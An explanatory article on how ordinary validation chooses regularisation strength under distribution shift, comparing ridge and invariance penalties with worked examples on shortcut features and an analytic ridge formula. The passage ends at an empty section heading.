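# Choosing penalty strength under distribution shift: when ordinary validation picks too much regularisation

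## Penalties, validation data and kinds of distribution shift

Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that a machine-learning model minimises in training, usually in the hope that the model will do better on new data. The penalty strength sets how much the penalty counts. Analysts usually choose it by training the model at several strengths, measuring each version on data kept out of training, and taking the best. This works well when the kept-out data resemble the data on which the model will later run. When the later data differ, the choice can be wrong. One criticism is that the procedure picks penalties that are too large and so makes models less robust. Published results show that it can pick penalties that are too small as well as too large, so the criticism does not hold in general. Whether it holds in a given case depends on the penalty and on what changed in the data.

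### The penalised objective

A supervised model predicts a label y (a diagnosis, a species) from an input x (an X-ray, a photograph). Training adjusts the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to make this sum as small as possible:

training loss + λ × penalty

The training loss is the average error on the training examples, and λ is the penalty strength (some papers write α). At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, the penalty term gets smaller, but the model fits the training data less closely. A robustness penalty is any penalty that researchers add to improve performance on changed data, and most belong to one of two families.

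A shrinkage penalty grows with the size of the model's weights. The standard example is the ridge or L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights and is closely related to weight decay in neural networks. It pulls the weights towards zero, which limits how closely the model can fit individual examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on bird photographs. With the usual ridge strength of 0.0001, the network classified every training image correctly. With a strength of 1.0, it classified 97.6% correctly.

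An invariance penalty grows with how much the model's internal representation, its predictions or its errors vary with some named factor or between data sources. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, after removing enough healthy women from the data that most of the remaining women had pneumonia and most of the men did not. A network can do well on such data by recognising the patient's sex. Their penalty compares the representations of men's and women's X-rays, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final prediction. It grows with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the distributions of the two sets. When λ is large, the two sets must be similar, so the final step has little information left about the patient's sex.

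Sex is a shortcut in this case, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label can change. Each patient's recorded sex is an auxiliary label, V, which the analyst needs in training but not when the model is in use.

A ridge penalty requires only the weights, whereas the MMD penalty requires someone to have identified the shortcut and recorded it. Their strengths are also on very different scales. In their bird experiments, Makar and colleagues tried ridge strengths of 0, 0.0001 and 0.001, and MMD strengths of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million. The smallest MMD strength is a million times the largest ridge strength, but this doesn't show which of the two constrains the network more, because values of λ are comparable only for the same penalty, model and data.

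### Choosing the strength on held-out data

Penalty strength, λ, is a hyperparameter, a setting that the analyst fixes before training. The analyst cannot choose it by minimising training loss, which is always lowest at λ = 0 because any positive penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data as closely as it could. Choosing λ therefore requires examples that were not used for training.

Practitioners therefore usually split the data into training, validation and test sets. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing as a common rule of thumb. The training set is used to fit the parameters and the validation set to compare hyperparameters, while the test set stays untouched until the end. A separate test set is needed because the chosen candidate is the one with the lowest validation error, and part of that low error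 will be luck. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) accordingly says the final estimate should come from data not used in any earlier stage.

The candidate penalty strengths normally form a grid, a short list of values spaced by powers of ten. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) tried five values for a small neural network, from 0.00001 to 0.1. For logistic regression, they tried values of the setting C from 0.01 to 100. In scikit-learn, the software library they used, C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so the largest C gives the weakest penalty.

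A small validation set gives noisy comparisons, and setting examples aside leaves fewer for training. K-fold cross-validation eases both problems:

1. Divide the available examples at random into K parts, or folds, of about equal size.
2. For each candidate λ, train the model K times, each time leaving out a different fold, and measure the error on the fold left out.
3. Average the K errors, and choose the λ with the lowest average.
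4. Train once more on all the examples with that λ.

With five candidate penalty strengths and five folds, cross-validation requires 25 training runs before the final one. When K, the number of folds, equals the number of examples, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

Ordinary validation, whether with one split or K folds, chooses the candidate with the best unweighted accuracy or loss on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, called the source. The target is the distribution on which the model will run. Using more folds makes the estimate of source error steadier but cannot bring it closer to the target error, because random splitting gives every fold the same make-up as the rest. Volpi and colleagues note that, under a shift, cross-validation on the training data is a biased estimator of the model's accuracy. A test set from the same pool has the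 same defect, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

### Covariate shift and correlation shift

Source and target can differ in many ways, and two matter most for the choice of λ.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) differs between source and target, but the rule from input to label, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat, but training put little weight on accuracy for pictures that look like cartoons.

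Under correlation shift, the link between the label and a shortcut changes. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the example of source photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A model can learn to identify the animal from the ground, and it will then fail on a target with many cows on sand and camels on grass. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) defines the shift strictly. Under its definition, the proportion of cows to camels and the appearance of each animal on each ground stay the same, and only P(V | y), how often each animal appears on each ground, changes.

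The condition on proportions excludes label shift, in which the frequency of the labels changes. Volpi and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same.

Covariate shift and correlation shift can overlap. If a photograph shows the animal only as a blur on green ground, the sensible guess in the source is "cow", but in a target where cows and camels are equally common on grass, the two labels are equally likely. P(y | x) has changed for that image, so this is not covariate shift. But if every photograph shows the animal clearly, the image determines the label, P(y | x) is the same in both distributions, and the correlation shift is also a covariate shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies tasks of this kind, where the object's own features are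 perfectly informative and the shortcut is only partly so. A network may still learn the shortcut, and the change in P(y | V), the probability of the label given the ground alone, then makes it less accurate on the target.

For this reason, *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the shifts on features rather than whole inputs. It assumes that source and target share one labelling rule, and looks at the features that do not cause the label. Such a feature contributes to correlation shift if it occurs in both distributions but its link to the label differs, and to diversity shift if it occurs in only one, as a cartoon style might. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

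Ye and colleagues also estimated both quantities on existing benchmarks. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift, and most of the training methods they compared beat plain training on at most one kind. Visual inspection is a poor guide to which kind is present. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its later replica ImageNet-V2 look practically the same to a person, yet Ye and colleagues found a non-trivial correlation shift between them.

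### Water birds and land birds

The running example is a correlation shift whose strength researchers can set. Makar and colleagues cut gulls (water birds) and warblers (land birds) out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The label is the type of bird, and the auxiliary label V is the background. The background matches the bird in 90% of the source images, and a series of test sets has other rates of matching.

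The images fall into four groups by type of bird and background. The two groups in which the background matches the bird are called aligned, and the other two conflicting. The table shows how 1,000 images would divide among the groups in the source and in the balanced distribution (P°), assuming equal numbers of each type of bird. P° is the source changed only to make bird and background independent.

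| Group | Type | Source | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | Aligned | 450 | 250 |
| Land bird on land | Aligned | 450 | 250 |
| Water bird on land | Conflicting | 50 | 250 |
| Land bird on water | Conflicting | 50 | 250 |

A classifier that identifies birds only by the background is right on 90% of source images, 50% of balanced images, and 10% of target images if the target reverses the source, so that only one background in ten matches the bird. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures such changes by the ordinary correlation coefficient between the label and the attribute, here the background. The coefficient is 0.8, 0 and −0.8 for these three distributions.

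The example is easy to confuse with its older form, the Waterbirds dataset of Sagawa and colleagues. Waterbirds uses many more species, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of its training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same dataset, calls the groups with matching backgrounds the majority groups and the others the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with standard training. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3% when they weighted the groups as in the training data, but its accuracy on its worst group was 60.0%.

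In the Waterbirds validation set, Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, and they stress that a typical application would not have such a set. Choosing λ on it is therefore not ordinary validation, even when the criterion is plain accuracy, because half of the images are conflicting. If they had instead split off a validation set of the same relative size at random from data like their training set, it would have held about 14 water birds on land. Misclassifying all 14 would have lowered the average accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

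### What "too large" means

The source-optimal penalty is the strength that minimises expected error on the source, and the target-optimal penalty minimises it on the target. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, draw the same distinction for ridge penalties and note that an analyst could approximate either optimum with a large validation set from the corresponding distribution. Ordinary validation estimates the source-optimal penalty, and may miss even that because the validation sample is finite and the grid of penalties is coarse.

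A chosen penalty is too large when it is larger than the target-optimal penalty, and the phrase has no other meaning. Suppose an analyst tries three strengths and (with invented numbers) finds these errors:

| λ | Source error | Error on target A | Error on target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 15% |

Ordinary validation picks a penalty of 0.1, which is too large for target A and too small for target B, although the model, the source data and the selection procedure are the same in both cases. Without some knowledge of the target, nobody can tell from the source column whether the penalty is too large or too small.

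A penalty can be too large or too small at any numerical value of λ. A ridge strength of 0.0001 can be too large, and an MMD strength of 10 million can be too small. Even zero can be too large. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that the best ridge penalty for a shifted target is sometimes negative. When it is negative, every candidate on a grid that starts at zero is too large. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the opposite error in models with few parameters for the amount of data, where a severe covariate shift put the target-optimal penalty far above the source-optimal one.

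The definition also does not measure how much a poorly chosen penalty raises target error. If target error hardly varies between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, a penalty a hundred times too large does almost no harm, but where the error curve is steep, being off by a factor of two may do a lot. A claim that ordinary validation damages robustness therefore needs evidence of both the direction of the error in λ and the resulting loss of target accuracy.

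## The argument that ordinary validation chooses too large a penalty

The case against ordinary validation concerns targets where a shortcut has become less reliable. It has three premises:

1. Ordinary validation ranks the candidate models by their accuracy on source data.
2. Models that rely more on the shortcut have higher accuracy on source data.
3. Reliance on the shortcut grows with the penalty strength, λ.

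If all three premises hold, source accuracy rises with λ because shortcut use does, and the candidate with the best validation score has a larger penalty than is best for the target. The reasoning is valid, so any objection must be to a premise. Most of the dispute is about whether shortcut use rises with λ. If it falls instead, the same reasoning implies that ordinary validation picks too small a penalty.

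### Two models with invented scores

Suppose an analyst trains two models on the bird photographs, with different penalty strengths, and (with invented numbers) finds these accuracies:

| Model | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Source (90% aligned) | Balanced (50% aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| B | 97% | 50% | 92.3% | 73.5% |

Model B relies heavily on the background. Its source accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 50 = 92.3%, compared with 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8% for model A, so ordinary validation picks B. On the balanced distribution, A is 12.5 points more accurate. On a target that reverses the source proportions, with one image in ten aligned, A scores 81.2% and B scores 54.7%.

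B gains 5 points on aligned images and loses 30 on conflicting ones, so its overall accuracy is higher whenever aligned images outnumber conflicting ones by more than six to one. In this source the ratio is nine to one. In the Waterbirds training data it is nineteen to one, so a model could lose almost 19 points on conflicting images for every point it gained on aligned ones and still have higher overall accuracy.

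The calculation does not involve λ. Validation has picked too large a penalty if B has the larger one, and too small a penalty if B has the smaller one. Selection by source accuracy favours models that use the shortcut, so whether it favours large or small penalties depends on how the penalty affects shortcut use.

### Source accuracy and shortcut use

The first premise is true by definition. The argument also depends on the shortcut being present in the validation data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that it often is. They add that tuning in published evaluations often uses validation sets with many minority-group examples, which makes it look easier than it would be in practice.

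Makar and colleagues used ordinary validation to choose the ridge strength of their comparison networks, and those networks did worse under shift than their own method. But they do not report which of the three strengths validation selected, and the largest was only 0.001, so their result is not evidence that the chosen penalty was too large.

The second premise, that models that use shortcuts score higher on the source, is often true. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give the example of boats photographed against blue backgrounds. The background is useful evidence as long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds. It helps most when the model cannot always recognise the object itself. If a model can recognise every boat from the boat alone, the background adds nothing, and a model that ignores it does just as well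 on the source.

The premise can therefore fail. In the chest X-ray experiment, Makar and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On the unshifted source data, their weighted MMD method scored 0.85 and the ridge network scored 0.71. On the target data, where sex and pneumonia were unrelated, they scored 0.75 and 0.62. The weighted MMD method was better on both, so an analyst choosing between these two models by source performance would have picked the one that did better on the target.

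### How shrinkage can favour a shortcut

Ridge regression penalises every feature's weight in the same way. A feature whose values vary little needs a larger weight to affect the prediction as much as one whose values vary a lot. Using it therefore incurs a larger penalty, even if it is perfectly reliable.

A small invented example makes this exact. Let y be +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds. The model sees two numbers. The bird feature is 0.1y, so it is always right but faint. The background feature, v, is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches y in 90% of images. With unlimited data, ridge regression chooses the weights w and u that minimise

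average of (y − 0.1wy − uv)² + λ(w² + u²)

Let b = 0.1w be the bird's contribution to the prediction. The penalty is then λ(100b² + u²), so a contribution of a given size costs a hundred times as much when it comes from the bird as when it comes from the background. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

b = (0.36 + λ) / D and u = 80λ / D, where D = (1 + 100λ)(1 + λ) − 0.64

| λ | Bird's contribution (b) | Background's contribution (u) | Accuracy on conflicting images |
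|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0% |

On conflicting images, the bird's and the background's contributions have opposite signs, so the classifier gets all of these images wrong once the background's contribution is larger, at λ of about 0.0046. As λ increases, the background's contribution rises at first and then falls because a very large penalty shrinks both contributions, but its ratio to the bird's contribution keeps growing.

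In this example, shortcut use, measured by that ratio, grows with λ. Ordinary validation still doesn't select too large a penalty, because the second premise fails. The classifier is right on every source image at λ = 0, but on only 90% of them at λ = 0.01. Validation would select a harmful ridge penalty only if something else made a positive penalty improve accuracy on the source. The usual reason is noise in a limited sample, which shrinkage helps to average out.

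Bombari and Mondelli analyse that case for linear ridge regression. Their inputs have a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which is correlated with the core. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core with an unrelated one (a truck pasted over the boat, with the blue background left in place) and take the covariance, C, between the model's output and the original label. With no penalty and more examples than input dimensions, the expected value of C is zero. They then prove three things, on the conditions that the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that examples are plentiful relative to dimensions:

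- As λ rises from zero, the source loss at first falls.
- Over a range that starts at zero, C rises with λ.
- The λ with the lowest source loss lies inside that range.

A penalty slightly below the source optimum would therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut with almost no increase in source loss, since the loss curve is flat near its minimum. This is the best theoretical support for the criticism, but it does not prove that the target-optimal penalty is smaller, because C gives only a lower bound on target error. If outputs and labels have mean zero and variance one, the squared error on data with unrelated backgrounds is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.04 when C is 0.2 and 0.4 when C is 0.6. This bound rises with λ, but that does not show which λ minimises the actual error. The variance assumption also fits ridge regression poorly, because the outputs shrink as λ grows.

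C also rises only up to a point. In their experiments, it rose until λ reached about 1 on synthetic data and about 10 on coloured handwritten digits. Beyond that, both C and the model's outputs fell towards zero.

An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, can also favour shortcuts because it tends to leave a model with few features. According to *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025), L1 can amplify a shortcut that is highly correlated with a combination of several relevant features, because keeping the one shortcut adds less to the penalty than keeping all of them. The paper also finds that ridge penalties shrink relevant features along with the shortcut.

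### When a larger penalty reduces shortcut use

An invariance penalty aimed at the shortcut normally has the opposite effect. Makar and colleagues prove this for a linear model with an MMD penalty. Let Δ be the difference between the average image on water and the average image on land in balanced data. If the MMD between the two backgrounds is at most τ, the component of the weight vector along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. A larger λ lowers the MMD and so tightens this limit. The limit is also tighter when the backgrounds differ more, so the MMD penalty restrains a prominent shortcut the most, whereas a ridge penalty restrains it the least.

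If models that use the shortcut score higher on the source, ordinary validation will tend to pick too small a λ for such a penalty. The exception is an MMD penalty computed on correlated data without reweighting, which can also suppress useful features and so can be too large.

Even for shrinkage, a smaller penalty is not always better. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network with more parameters than examples, and it relied on the shortcut even with λ close to zero. They explain this with a simpler model, in which the first layer is random and fixed. When very wide, this model behaves like linear ridge regression with an effective penalty that stays positive at λ = 0, so turning off the explicit penalty does not remove the shrinkage. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a tanh activation function, the effective penalty was about 0.05.

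Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a stronger result about fitting the training data too well. They consider linear classifiers with more input dimensions than examples. The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the shortcut's link to the label can differ between them. In some cases, any learning method that classifies every training example correctly by some positive margin will almost certainly have an error of at least 50% at the worst setting of the shortcut. In the same cases, a two-stage method that does not fit the training data perfectly can reach an arbitrarily low error.

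A penalty too weak to prevent a perfect fit can therefore hurt robustness, but a stronger ridge penalty does not always fix this. The method that succeeds in the proof also uses the environment labels. Plain training with a strong ridge penalty can fit minority groups poorly, as it did in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

### Weak and strong penalties under two kinds of training

Sagawa and colleagues tested a weak and a strong ridge penalty, each with two kinds of training. Plain training minimises the average loss. Worst-group training, which they call group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The weak penalty was 0.0001 for both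 datasets, and the strong one was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

| Data and training | Average accuracy, weak → strong | Worst-group accuracy, weak → strong | Penalty with the better average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, plain | 97.3% → 95.7% | 60.0% → 21.3% | Weak |
| CelebA, plain | 94.8% → 95.8% | 41.1% → 37.8% | Strong |
| Waterbirds, worst-group | 97.4% → 96.6% | 76.9% → 84.6% | Weak |
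| CelebA, worst-group | 94.7% → 93.5% | 41.1% → 86.7% | Weak |

The strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets under plain training and raised it on both under worst-group training. If the goal is worst-group accuracy, choosing the penalty by average accuracy gives the right penalty in the first row, too large a one in the second, and too small a one in the last two.

The second row shows the pattern the criticism predicts, but the loss there is only 3.3 points. In a related comparison of the same methods, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the worst-group accuracy of plain training on CelebA, so the drop could be chance. The losses from penalties that were too small were 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 45.6 on CelebA. An analyst who trains for the worst group would probably not select by average accuracy, so these two errors may be rarer in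 practice. Still, the experiment gives much stronger evidence of harm from too small a penalty than from too large a penalty.

Training accuracy explains the reversal. With the weak penalty, every network fitted almost all the training images, including the rare ones, so the two kinds of training differed little. With the strong penalty, no network could fit everything. Plain training keeps the average loss low by concentrating errors in the rare groups, and its training accuracy on the worst group dropped to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Worst-group training kept it at 97.5% and 93.4%. The strong penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so high training accuracy on the rare groups carried over to new images.

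The comparison covers only two strengths per dataset, too few to locate an optimum. Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate for the strong penalty, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so λ may not account for the whole difference. On a third dataset, of sentence pairs, they tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10 with a language model, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty.

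### Newer experiments with weight decay

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also contradict the idea that shortcut use always grows with shrinkage. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports results for seven weight-decay strengths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a planted shortcut whose correlation with the label was 0.95. Accuracy without the shortcut was highest, at about 58%, for strengths between 0.05 and 0.3. At 0.01 and below, the weights kept growing throughout training and the network went on using the shortcut. At 0.5 and above, the penalty suppressed learning in general. So increasing weight decay from the weak end of the grid to the middle reduced reliance on the shortcut. Whether ordinary validation would pick too much or too little weight decay here depends on where source accuracy peaks.

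The same work shows that the outcome depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. At a fixed penalty strength of 0.1, accuracy without the shortcut was 78.2% when the correlation was 0.5, but 10.2%, about chance for ten classes, when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. In that case the training data contained no conflicting images, so relying on the shortcut was never a mistake during training.

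*Elastic Representation* (2025) reports a similar trend for penalties on the size of a network's internal representation. On CelebA, accuracy on the two blond groups rose gradually with the penalty strength and eventually exceeded the average accuracy. The gain lasts only until the penalty overwhelms the classification loss.

The form of weight decay also matters. Gradient descent with L2 adds the penalty to the training loss, while AdamW, a widely used optimiser, shrinks the weights in a separate step. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) compares the two at equal training loss, on a shortcut that is either concentrated in a few input coordinates or spread over many. When the shortcut reversed at test time, AdamW did much better than gradient descent with L2 if the shortcut was concentrated, and much worse if it was spread out. With L2, all 3,920 test predictions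 were the same for both versions of the shortcut.

A likely reason is that AdamW's weight decay acts as a cap on each weight, while L2 limits the overall length of the weight vector. The cap restricts a concentrated shortcut, which needs a few large weights, more than a spread-out one, which can have the same influence through many small weights. A finding about weight decay and shortcuts with one optimiser may therefore not hold for another.

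Weight decay can also confuse comparisons between robustness methods. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that train a network with masks marking the irrelevant parts of an image. For four of them, accuracy did not change with the share of images that had masks, and how little they relied on spurious features was closely tied to weight decay. Another method was unaffected by weight decay and failed only when it had no masks. If researchers compare these methods at a single weight-decay setting, they may credit a method with an effect of weight decay.

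### Underfitting and lucky candidates

Plain underfitting is easy to mistake for the error in the argument. The penalty is so large that the model learns too little of anything, and accuracy falls on the source as well as the target. Ordinary validation therefore rejects the penalty, even though it uses no information about the shift. This happened with the strong penalty on Waterbirds under plain training, which was disastrous for the worst group but also lowered average accuracy. To support the argument, an experiment has to find a smaller penalty that does worse on the source and better on the target.

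The other error is overfitting the validation set, which makes the choice depend more on luck as the number of candidates grows. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) distinguishes this from a mismatch between source and target, and compares 64 configurations per task that vary six settings at once, including weight decay. If 64 candidates all had a true accuracy of 92% and made their errors independently, the best would score about 94% on 1,000 validation images. This luck does not favour large penalties over small ones.

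A larger validation set reduces random error in the comparison but doesn't correct for the distribution shift. Suppose the errors of models A and B are independent within each group of images. With 1,000 source images for validation, A would beat B by chance about one time in ten. With 10,000, B would win almost every time, so the extra data would make the analyst more likely to choose the model that does worse on the balanced distribution.

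## How the best ridge penalty moves when the data change

For ridge regression on uncorrelated features, a formula gives whether the λ that is best on the source is too large, too small or exactly right for the target. Unlike the three-premise argument, the formula does not depend on a shortcut. It applies to covariate shifts in which some features vary more in the target than in the source and others vary less, and the result depends on which features those are.

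### The error from each feature

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise: y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise. The features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and feature j has variance d_j in the source. The noise level τ is the noise variance divided by the number of training examples.

When the training loss is the average squared error, the expected error of ridge regression follows in four steps:

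1. Because the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression fits each weight separately. Without noise, the weight on feature j would be d_jβ_j/(d_j + λ), which falls short of the true β_j by λβ_j/(d_j + λ).
2. Noise in the training labels adds a random error to the weight, with variance τd_j/(d_j + λ)².
3. The expected squared error of the weight is the squared shortfall plus this variance, or (λ²β_j² + τd_j)/(d_j + λ)².
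4. An error in a weight does more damage when the feature varies more. So multiply by w_j, the variance of feature j in the data on which the model is judged, and add up the features.

The result is

E(λ) = Σ w_j (λ²β_j² + τd_j) / (d_j + λ)²

E is the excess error, the squared error beyond the label noise that no model could predict. On the source, w_j equals d_j. On a target, w_j is the target variance, but d_j keeps its source value because the model was trained on the source.

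The formula assumes that the features are uncorrelated in the target too. It also treats the training sample's variances as equal to the true ones, which is reasonable when examples far outnumber features. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives the same two terms for the unshifted case, using the sample variances.

To find the best λ for one feature, differentiate its term. Leaving out w_j, the derivative is

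2d_j(λβ_j² − τ) / (d_j + λ)³

This is negative when λ is below τ/β_j² and positive when λ is above it. The best penalty for feature j alone is therefore λ = τ/β_j², whatever the feature's variance in the source or the target. This penalty is smaller for features with larger coefficients, because shrinking their weights loses more signal relative to the noise it removes.

Ridge regression has only one λ for all the features, so the best value is a compromise. Setting the derivative of the whole sum to zero gives

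λ* = τ / (weighted average of the β_j²), where feature j has weight w_jd_j/(d_j + λ*)³

The best penalty, λ*, always lies between the smallest and largest of the penalties that would be best for each feature alone. If a shift makes one feature more important, λ* moves towards that feature's own best penalty, provided the error curve has a single minimum. Ordinary validation therefore picks too large a penalty when the shift gives more weight to features with large coefficients, and too small a one when it gives more weight to features with small coefficients.

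Because λ* appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. Timmermans and Alvarez solve the unshifted version by putting a guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. They prove that this converges when the noise is small enough. The equation occasionally had more than one solution in their tests, but this had a negligible effect on error.

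### Two features and two targets

Suppose τ = 0.1 and there are two features. Feature 1 has a large coefficient (β₁² = 1) but varies little in the source (d₁ = 0.1). Feature 2 has a small coefficient (β₂² = 0.01) but varies a lot in the source (d₂ = 1). The best penalty for feature 1 alone is 0.1, and for feature 2 alone it is 10.

In target A, feature 1 varies ten times as much as in the source, and feature 2 varies a tenth as much. In target B, feature 1 does not vary at all. The table gives the excess error at three penalty strengths.

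| Data | w₁, w₂ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 3.42 | λ = 10 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.1, 1 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 3.42 |
| Target A | 1, 0.1 | 0.508 | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.10 |
| Target B | 0, 1 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 10 |

The first column of errors can be checked by hand. At λ = 0.1, feature 1 contributes (0.01 + 0.01)/0.2² = 0.5 per unit of variance, and feature 2 contributes (0.0001 + 0.1)/1.1² = 0.083. Multiplying by the feature variances and adding gives a source error of 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.083 = 0.133 and a target A error of 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.083 = 0.508.

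With enough validation data from the source, an analyst would choose a λ of about 3.42. This is about 34 times the best value for target A and nearly doubles the error there. For target B, it is about a third of the best value and raises the error by about a fifth.

The overshoot is severe in this example because the signal is weak. On the source, a model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 0.11, and the best ridge model only lowers this to 0.106. Strongly shrinking feature 1 adds little error on the source because the feature barely varies there. On target A, predicting zero gives an error of 1.0, and a well-chosen penalty halves it.

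With more data, ordinary validation overshoots the best penalty by less. With 100 times as many examples, τ falls to 0.001, and the best λ is about 0.0011 on the source and 0.0010 on target A, so the penalty chosen on the source is nearly right for A. For target B the best λ is 0.1, so validation still picks a penalty that is far too small, but the error on B is only about 0.001 with either penalty.

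An analyst who knew the quantities in the formula could calculate the target-optimal penalty directly. Under covariate shift, w can be estimated from unlabelled target inputs, but estimating β and τ requires labelled source data. Timmermans and Alvarez estimate β and the noise variance from preliminary fits and get near-optimal penalties on synthetic data, but they did not test the method under a shift. Patil and colleagues point to Wang's (2023) method for covariate shift, which fits a lightly penalised ridge model to the source data and uses its predictions as substitute labels for tuning. The method has guarantees when there are few features, but Patil and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether it works when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples.

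### Coefficients of equal size

If every β_j² equals the same value β², the weighted average in the formula for λ* is also β², whatever the weights. The best penalty is then τ/β² on the source and every target, so covariate shift does not change it.

Patil and colleagues prove a more general version. In their model the coefficients are random, with mean zero and equal variance, and are uncorrelated with one another. The features may be correlated, and there may be more of them than examples. If p is the number of features and n the number of examples, the best penalty for the average error over such coefficients is

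λ* = (p/n) / (signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected sum of the squared coefficients divided by the noise variance. The formula is the same as τ/β², with β² replaced by its average. It does not include the target's covariance matrix, which lists the variances and covariances of its features. Patil and colleagues conclude that an analyst can therefore ignore the covariate shift and tune the penalty on source data. They add that the assumption is usually unrealistic. In most real problems some features matter much more than others, as in the two-feature example.

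Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, find a similar contrast for training data made up of clusters with different input distributions. When the coefficients are random, one optimally tuned ridge model fitted to all the data always beats an ensemble of separately tuned models. When the coefficients are fixed, which approach does better depends on the coefficients and on how the input distributions differ.

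### Coefficients that change

So far the coefficients have been the same in source and target. Patil and colleagues also study regression shift, in which the features keep their distribution but the coefficients change. For a single feature with source coefficient β and target coefficient β₀ of the same sign, the same kind of calculation gives

λ* = d(β/β₀ − 1) + τ/(ββ₀)

When β₀ = β, the first term vanishes and the formula reduces to τ/β². Suppose d = 1, β = 1 and τ = 0.1, so the source-optimal penalty is 0.1. If the coefficient halves in the target, the best penalty rises to 1.2, because the model's weight is now too large and shrinking it helps. If it doubles, the best penalty falls to −0.45.

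A nonlinear relationship can have the same effect even when P(y | x) stays the same, because the best straight line depends on where the inputs lie. This is why Kouw and Loog found in simulations that validation on source data picks too small a penalty when the target inputs are more spread out (*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, 2016).

Correlation shift also changes coefficients. When a shortcut becomes less reliable, its coefficient is smaller in the target than in the source, so the shortcut considered alone needs a larger ridge penalty than validation would pick. If the coefficient changes sign, the best weight ridge can give the shortcut is zero, which requires an infinite penalty. In both cases validation picks too small a penalty, the opposite of the criticism that it picks too large a one. But a shortcut is normally correlated with the features it stands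 in for, and a larger ridge penalty can then move weight from those features to the shortcut. The one-feature formula omits this effect, so it cannot determine whether shortcut problems need a larger or smaller penalty.

### What a negative penalty does

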